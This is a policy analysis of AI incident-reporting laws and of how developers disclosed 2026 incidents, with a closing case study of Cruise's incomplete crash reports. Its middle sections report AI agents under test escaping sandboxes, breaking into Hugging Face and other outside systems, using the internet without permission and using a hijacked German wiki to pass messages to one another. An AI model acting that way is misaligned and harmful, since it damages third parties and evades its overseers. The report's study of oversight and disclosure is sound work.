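Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It has the same penalty caps as New York's amended law, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives both deadlines. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the incident, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. If that is right, Illinois gives developers less room to delay than New York does.

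The law's main innovation is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which large developers must hire to check whether they comply with the rules on safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind. The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

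Audits can make a small fine more effective. Suppose a report would cost a developer $500,000 and the fine for not reporting is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is one in five, not reporting costs $200,000 on average, so the developer doesn't report. If audits raise the chance of discovery to three in five, not reporting costs $600,000 on average, so the developer reports. Tripling the fine to $3 million would have the same effect without audits.

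These audits probably won't raise the chance of discovery by that much. The auditor has to check whether the developer complies with the framework rules, but doesn't have to search its logs for hidden incidents. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Still, an auditor who asks how the developer responds to incidents may well find one that it never reported.

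The audits and the shorter deadline won't help if an event doesn't count as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. In all three states, a developer may therefore not have to report agents that escape from a test and break into another company without injuring anyone.

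### Daily fines in Congress

Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. The bill would create an AI safety board in the US Department of Commerce and require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

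Under the Senate bill, a developer that broke the rules could owe up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). This figure deserves some caution, because Mills also dates the European Union's first information requests to 1 September, several days after the press had reported them. On 1 October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked the sponsors' attempt to force a Senate vote. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

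Warner had introduced a different bill in July. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model was available in breach of the rule. Unlike the fines in the state laws, it has no stated maximum.

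The July bill has a large loophole, however. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over to the agency. A developer could therefore release a model without telling anyone, wait for a warning, and then comply to avoid the fine. Withdrawing a popular product would be embarrassing and expensive, but the developer would have gained a few weeks on its competitors. The bill also leaves incident reports voluntary, so the threat of a fine would not push developers to file them.

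The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is a bill that would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose fines of up to $2 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, and two Democrats have cosponsored it.

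Moran's bill also gives some protection to companies that report. Materials created only to prepare a report could not be used against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. This is weaker than leniency, because the company could still owe the full fine for the underlying breach if other evidence proved it. But it addresses careful lawyers' fear that a report will be used as evidence in court, which California's law does not. Of these American laws and bills, Moran's comes closest to what the earlier calculations favoured, which was a high penalty for companies that stay silent and a lower one for those that report.

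Daily fines can become large if a company stays silent for long enough. In the earlier example, where the chance of discovery was one in five, the fine for silence had to reach $50 million before reporting became cheaper. A daily fine reaches that total in 200 days at $250,000 a day, or in 25 days at $2 million a day.

But a daily fine also discourages developers from reporting late. A developer that has hidden an incident for 100 days at $250,000 a day would owe $25 million if it reported the incident, while its expected fine for those days if it stays quiet is only $5 million. The gap grows by $200,000 each day, so the developer has less and less reason to report. A legislature could prevent this by waiving the accumulated fine for companies that report before the authority finds out.

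### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a similar duty but a tiny fine. A developer whose system took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a millionth of the hypothetical developer's $20 billion turnover.

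The Act allows a fine only if a company doesn't tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, if it is a large foreign company that hasn't appointed a local representative, or if it disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that doesn't submit its safety results therefore risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct this. The ministry also promised not to impose fines during a grace period of at least a year.

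The order matters more than the fine, because a developer that can ignore a $20,000 fine may not be able to ignore an order to suspend a service in a country where it has millions of users. The rule on local representatives supports this, because the ministry needs someone in Korea to receive its questions and orders.

Japan's AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, has no fines. It makes companies responsible for cooperating with government policy, and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice. It doesn't set a deadline for reporting incidents. A Japanese company that deals with the same ministries for decades still has good reasons to follow their advice. A foreign developer has fewer reasons to answer questions it dislikes, so the government would probably learn least from companies that are already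 uncooperative.

### The White House accord

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of future regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

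The accord has no penalty for breaking its pledges, unlike the earlier model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues. State law might provide one in some cases. If a signatory told the public that an outside auditor had approved its testing when none had, an attorney general could sue over the misleading statement, as California has sued OpenAI. A company that signed and then quietly did little would be much harder to sue.

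External auditors could still find things a company would rather not know, but the accord lets each company decide how much an auditor sees. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

### The regimes side by side

| | Who must report | What | By when | To whom | Highest penalty | Who enforces | In force |
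|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The European Union | Developers of models with systemic risk | New models and serious incidents | Two weeks for models; "without undue delay" for incidents | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation, large developers only | Attorney General | January 2026 |
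| New York | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones, large developers only | Attorney General | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones | Attorney General | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
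| Schatz and Warner bill | Developers of new models | The model itself | Before release | Federal government | $250,000 per violation per day, as reported | AI safety board, as reported | Not law |
| South Korea | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Results of safety measures | No deadline in the Act for incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30m won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
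| Japan | Nobody; companies are expected to cooperate | Nothing specific | No deadline | Not applicable | None | Nobody; the government can advise | September 2025 |
| White House accord | Nobody; six companies agreed to safety measures | Nothing by law | No legal deadline | Not applicable | None | Nobody | Signed September 2026; not law |

Nobody can yet compare the outcomes of most of these regimes. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, the Senate bill may never take effect, and South Korea has not started imposing fines. Even when reports begin to arrive, comparing the number each regime receives will be misleading. New York could receive more reports than California because its fines are higher, its deadline is shorter, or developers have had more incidents.

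### What developers objected to

Developers have objected more openly to overlapping laws and intrusive duties than to fines. The clearest example is Anthropic's draft federal law, which became public in October 2026. Developers would still have to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, now to the Department of Commerce. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic therefore accepted the duty to report but wanted a single federal one.

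Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. It is debatable whether its own draft is strong enough. The government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's definition of catastrophic risk and the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Neither press account mentions a fine.

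The industry responded similarly to a bipartisan House bill. The bill would fine developers $1 million per violation, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to its audits and data-sharing rules, which critics said could put trade secrets at risk. That worry may be sincere. But a company can easily accept a fine it never expects to pay, and audits make payment more likely, so opposing them can weaken the fine without reducing its amount.

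The main evidence that developers also resist the fines themselves comes from New York, where the caps fell by 90% after the industry lobbied. This evidence is weak because accounts of the lobbying do not separate objections to the fines from objections to the deadline or to the bill as a whole.

Supporters of stricter laws have not concentrated on fines either. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They argued that transparency would remain inadequate without binding standards, but they did not propose a specific penalty. RAISE Act 2.0 is unusual because the size of the fine is central to the argument.

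Opponents of regulation have mostly rejected any new duties. Trump said that existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The White House has argued that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

The complaint about a patchwork is partly justified. A developer with one serious incident may soon have to send reports to three states under two deadlines, and each state may ask for slightly different information. The developer would probably write one report to meet the 72-hour deadline and adapt it for California. The extra paperwork would cost money, but not much for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

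Overlapping laws also strengthen the incentive to report. A large developer that hid an incident from all three states could owe $3 million for a first violation instead of $1 million, and evidence that one state found could help the others. If Congress replaced the three laws with a single $1 million fine, compliance would be simpler, but developers would risk a smaller total fine for hiding an incident.

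### Congress has not overridden the states

By early December 2026, federal law had not overridden (pre-empted) any part of the California, New York or Illinois laws. Trump had tried to discourage state regulation with a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Such an order can pressure states, but it can't repeal their laws.

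Several proposals in Congress would have gone further. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). If the act passed in 2027, Illinois's first audits might not take place until 2030. Senate negotiators also discussed stopping states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, but their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

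Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the same month the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Their priorities could include safety standards and closer monitoring of AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the two parties could agree on rules for catastrophic risk. Democrats have largely resisted weakening the state laws, so a federal bill that overrides those laws will probably need stronger duties or penalties to win Democratic support. Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign such a bill.

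## What developers disclosed after the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several frontier developers learned that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. California's reporting law covered few such events, New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect, and the European Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The companies were therefore largely free to decide what to tell victims, authorities and the public.

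### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. On 20 July it linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a first account and promised a technical report. A week later it added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the services' owners.

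OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after recognizing it, which is very fast, but it had missed earlier warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI told the maker of the server's software the next day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

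### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had helped run the tests. It published its account on 30 July.

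The incidents went undetected for up to about three months, but Anthropic disclosed them publicly six days after finding them. By then it had reached only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The cases that outsiders brought out

Meta's case became public when The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during a test and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the hack on Wednesday 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates the first press report to Thursday 6 August, which must be a day late, since Reuters already had Meta's statement on Wednesday.

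*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called that statement brief and vague. Two days after the statement, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was still asking Meta when it had detected the attack, when it had told the victim and whether it had told any federal agency. Meta had also used Irregular for its test. If Irregular passed on Anthropic's warning on 27 July, Meta knew for nine days before it said anything publicly, but that is a guess.

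Google waited much longer to disclose that its model had entered outside companies' systems in May. It knew about three such cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Google said the cases didn't warrant publication because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped by itself, and Anthropic published that case along with the others.

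OpenAI had two more cases. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The other case is the June intrusion into Australian government systems mentioned in California's complaint. It involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

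In the table, a dash means that these accounts give no date or reason.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Authority told | Public | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | European Commission, reportedly before 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | The victim, then OpenAI's own investigation |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached | European Commission, reportedly before 30 July | 30 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's announcement |
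| Meta | — | — | — | — | 5 August | Press report |
| Google | May | July | — | — | September | Question from a newspaper |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | — | European Commission, date undisclosed | 5 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 10 September | — | — |

### Would the reports have been on time?

California's 15-day reporting deadline did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes this to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the lack of injuries was the bigger reason.

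European law was not much clearer. The Next Web points out that the reporting duty applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

The next table shows when reports would have been due if the laws had covered these events. For Google and Medicare, it assumes that the company learned of the incident on the last day of the month, which is the assumption most generous to the company.

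| Case | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (European Code, serious cyber breach) | 15 days (California) | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Told the victim on 20 July, published on 21 July |
| Anthropic | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August | Told victims on 27 July, published on 30 July |
| Google | 3 August | 5 August | 15 August | Published in September |
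| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 3 September | 5 September | 15 September | Told the Australian government on 10 September |

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face would have met every deadline. Anthropic's announcement came a day after the European deadline, although its private notice to the Commission may have been in time. Google would have missed all three deadlines unless it told an authority privately. In the Medicare case, OpenAI missed the two shorter deadlines no matter which day in August it found out, and it met California's only if it found out on or after August 26.

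All these deadlines run from discovery, so when a report is due depends heavily on what counts as discovering an incident. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal server, which responders found on 5 July, had counted as a serious breach, the European Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. An official might not have read or understood the report in time, but asking whether it was safe to resume testing would have been very useful that week.

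### What the Commission knew beforehand

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

The claim is plausible but rests on the word of unnamed officials, who gave no dates and had an interest in showing that Europe's rules were working. Neither company mentions the Commission in its public account. OpenAI would have had to act very quickly, because it recognised its own role on 20 July and published its account the next day, while Anthropic had most of a week. The phrase "before they become public" can only refer to OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July.

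Two other reports suggest that the companies were talking to authorities. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) attributes to Euronews the claim that the AI Office found both companies' voluntary explanations insufficient, which is better support for that claim than the second-hand Chinese report.

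However, the early briefing was not the same as an incident report, and it seems to have given the Commission advance warning without much detail. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express' fuller version of the Reuters story, an official said the companies would send more information and the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

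Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI filed a formal incident report about the German wiki. He would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". A fixed deadline may not have applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

### Why did they disclose?

The European and Californian laws require developers to report only to an authority, so they do not explain the public announcements. They may better explain the private notices. Even a company that doubts whether the AI Act covers its tests has good reason to brief the Commission if the alternative is a later dispute over whether the Act applies.

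Fear of fines doesn't explain the timing of the disclosures very well. OpenAI and Anthropic made their quickest disclosures in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. Google stayed silent through August, when the Commission had that power, and OpenAI took longer to disclose the Medicare and wiki cases than the Hugging Face one. This is weak evidence, because the later cases were also less dramatic and developers already knew in July that the Commission's powers were coming. Still, it suggests that developers had a stronger reason than fines to disclose in July.

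The risk of exposure probably prompted these disclosures. Outsiders had found or were about to publish the Hugging Face, Meta, Google and wiki cases before the developer said anything about its own role. In the earlier formula, p was close to 1, so silence would have saved the company very little. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and had already gone to law enforcement. OpenAI may have disclosed its role without this pressure, since it says its own security team discovered the activity, but it had little chance of keeping that role secret once Hugging Face was investigating.

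Anthropic's disclosure is the hardest to explain this way, because the two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. It could perhaps have kept quiet for years, but its chance of being found out had risen since OpenAI's announcement. Irregular worked for several developers, and one of Anthropic's models had published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Once Anthropic told the victims, it no longer controlled whether the incidents stayed secret, so its decision to notify them on 27 July is more revealing than its announcement three days later.

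Anthropic also stood to improve its reputation by disclosing. In its announcement, it commended OpenAI for publishing and then listed how its own incidents differed. For example, Anthropic had found them through a proactive review and considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Making that case would have been much harder if a newspaper had reported the incidents first. Disclosing second was also easier than disclosing first, because OpenAI's disclosure had already drawn the strongest reaction.

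Within days of OpenAI's first announcement, AI executives were demanding more details, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI promised a report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI published an update on 28 July and the technical report in August.

This probably did not amount to a norm. Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, and Meta's confirmation came less than a week later, but only because of a press report. Google knew about its cases in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs, but chose not to publish them. OpenAI's example may have encouraged companies to check their records more than it encouraged them to publish what they found.

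### Candour brought more questions

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop running tests of the kind that had led to the attack. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and promised "decisive action".

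Several of the letter's demands quote OpenAI's own announcement. One asks for all materials on cases where models used publicly exposed credentials, which OpenAI had disclosed less than a week earlier. A lawyer who had advised against publishing that update would have seen the demand as support for that advice. The letter does not mention Anthropic, which had disclosed its own incidents four days earlier. The attorneys general may have thought OpenAI's case more serious, given Anthropic credit for coming forward, or finished drafting before 30 July.

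Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta was more polite. She thanked the company for sharing its preliminary findings, then requested complete transcripts of the tests and answers to more than a dozen detailed questions by 7 September. She also asked whether any Meta model had broken into outside systems before, and why the company hadn't disclosed it.

More official action followed in the autumn, including the California subpoena and lawsuit, the European information requests and an Australian hearing on the Medicare case. The subpoena arrived a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI found those cases in its own review, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The European Commission is planning formal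 proceedings against the two companies that briefed it in July, according to Bloomberg.

An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, covers several developers. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

None of these authorities publicly offered a lower penalty in return for openness. Google avoided such questions about its own cases for about two months by keeping quiet, which other developers will have noticed. But scrutiny is less serious than a fine, and no one can know how harshly the authorities would have treated OpenAI or Anthropic if the companies had hidden the incidents and a journalist had found them.

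OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its agents had behaved. But the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew, and OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. A company that feared a lawsuit about its management would want these limits, although a narrow review is also quicker to finish. OpenAI itself published the dates of the warnings it had missed.

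The company also asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits that description, but the wiki takeover probably doesn't. The proposal may be sincere, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want a common rule. A company that discloses incidents voluntarily attracts scrutiny that competitors avoid by not disclosing theirs. The proposal would reduce that disadvantage if it required all developers to report what they found as well as monitor for it.

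### Why there is no reporting rate

The share of these cases that developers disclosed on their own initiative is not a reporting rate, because the count leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and other developers didn't mean they had had no incidents. Within two months, both Meta and Google had confirmed some.

The bias makes developers look more forthcoming than they are. Suppose companies discover ten incidents, disclose four and hide six, and two of the hidden ones leak. The public then knows of six incidents and sees a disclosure rate of 67%, but the true rate is 40%. If companies had hidden sixty incidents instead of six and two had leaked, the public would still see 67%, but the true rate would be about 6%.

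The disclosures also omit incidents that nobody has discovered. Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from one company's selected tests and can't be applied to a competitor with different models and controls. Companies don't agree on what to count, either. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control includes events that Google might not have thought worth mentioning.

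To estimate what share of incidents developers report, an authority would need a count that doesn't depend on companies' own disclosures. It could have auditors search a random sample of every developer's test logs for incidents, then check how many of those the developer had already reported.

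## Automated cars: the incomplete crash reports of Cruise

Companies that make or run automated cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator since 2021. In 2024 the regulator fined Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, for leaving the worst part of a crash out of its reports. The case is unusually well documented because Cruise commissioned an outside inquiry into what its staff had told officials and published the results.

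### The standing order

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says that before the order its sources of timely crash notices were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) lists more than 100 companies by name, so none of them has to work out whether it is covered. The order applies to automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible. The order covers a crash if the system was running during the impact or in the 30 seconds before it.

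Under the original order, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a tow or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It had to update that report on the tenth day. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems went into monthly reports, and a company with nothing new to report had to confirm this in a monthly statement. A company therefore had to file a false statement to hide a crash.

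The time limit starts when the company receives information about a crash from any source, including a press report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. A slow investigation doesn't postpone the report, although it can under New York's AI law. The company must report what it knows and add the rest later.

The report form has a section for a written account of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Companies can ask NHTSA to keep this account confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions its software was designed for. In 2021, the maximum penalty was $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million for a related series of violations. The fine for withholding a single report would take more than 13 years to reach that total.

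NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from June. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) aims to keep the safety benefits of reporting "while reducing unnecessary burdens". Companies now have five days instead of one to report a crash, and they no longer have to file a routine update on the tenth day or a monthly statement that they have nothing to report. They no longer have to report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance just because a vehicle was towed. They also don't have to report a minor collision in which another vehicle ran into an automated car, if the damage is $1,000 or less. The maximum penalty is now $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

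### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was severely injured.

Cruise employees spoke to NHTSA by video call the next morning. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), they described the crash without mentioning the dragging and tried to play a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging didn't play. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video later that day.

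According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that Cruise later signed, Cruise's written one-day and ten-day reports both left out everything the car did after it first stopped. Cruise filed the one-day report after handing over the video, and the ten-day report on 11 October. It first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November.

NHTSA therefore had the evidence that proved the omission before it received the incomplete report, and only needed to compare the two. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was the first to act publicly, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, ten days before Cruise corrected its federal report.

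### What each authority did

| Date | Who acted | Consequence | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | None |
| 2024, before the federal settlement | California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with at least two years of extra reporting | $1,500,000 |
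| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Deferred prosecution for three years | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | General Motors | Stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis | None |

Fortune (2024) calls the state's action a revocation, but the outside inquiry calls it a suspension. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

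The utilities commission's case shows how far a penalty can fall below the legal maximum. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million over allegations of a cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. Cruise (2024) dates its settlement offer to 5 January. SFist (2024) reported that the final penalty was 7.5% of the possible $1.5 million.

NHTSA's penalty was probably much closer to its maximum. Cruise's one-day report was incomplete for 31 days before the company corrected it, and its ten-day report for 23 days. At the 2021 and 2025 daily rates, the maximum for those 54 days would be between $1.24 million and $1.51 million. The theoretical maximum was higher because the settlement also covered Cruise's other crash reports, but the penalty was small mainly because the legal daily rate is modest.

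The consent order also made Cruise report much more than before. Cruise had to tell NHTSA every 90 days how many cars it ran in each postcode and how far they drove. It also had to report software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. After a review of its earlier reports, Cruise added necessary details to four more of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. General Motors left the robotaxi business less than three months after the settlement, so NHTSA probably learned little from the additional reporting.

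The criminal charge was more serious than the $500,000 fine suggests. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and prosecutors can revive the case if the company breaks its agreement with them. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and sharing some legally privileged documents. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation, so the credit was for cooperation rather than self-reporting.

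### Which of these could have deterred Cruise?

Cruise paid $2,112,500 to the three authorities, about the yearly cost of ten engineers at $200,000 each. Losing its permits stopped its business. Nine senior figures, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, left after the crash, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Carscoops. Anyone comparing these consequences in advance would have given the fines little weight.

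California also acted much sooner, suspending Cruise 22 days after the crash, while NHTSA took almost a year to settle. By then, many of the managers in charge at the time of the crash had left, so the penalty fell on the company and its owners.

But not all of the loss can be attributed to the incomplete report. Dragging a pedestrian was a serious safety failure in itself, and California might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described it fully on the first day. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding as reasons for its withdrawal. However, EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* reports that the inquiry blamed the suspension on Cruise's conduct towards officials, calling it a "self-inflicted wound".

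### Did anyone weigh the fines?

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why regulators had not heard about the dragging. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They concluded that Cruise's leaders and staff had not intentionally misled regulators. They blamed technical trouble, bad decisions and misplaced priorities (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

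Fear of bad press seems to have been the main reason Cruise's reports were incomplete. In the first two days, Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the accident, according to notes on the inquiry by the blogger Luu. They told officials and journalists that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but left out what Cruise's car did afterwards. In three meetings with officials, a poor internet connection prevented the full video from playing, and nobody from Cruise described the missing part. In its summary of the findings, Cruise also blamed an "us versus them" attitude to government officials and a basic misunderstanding of what regulators required.

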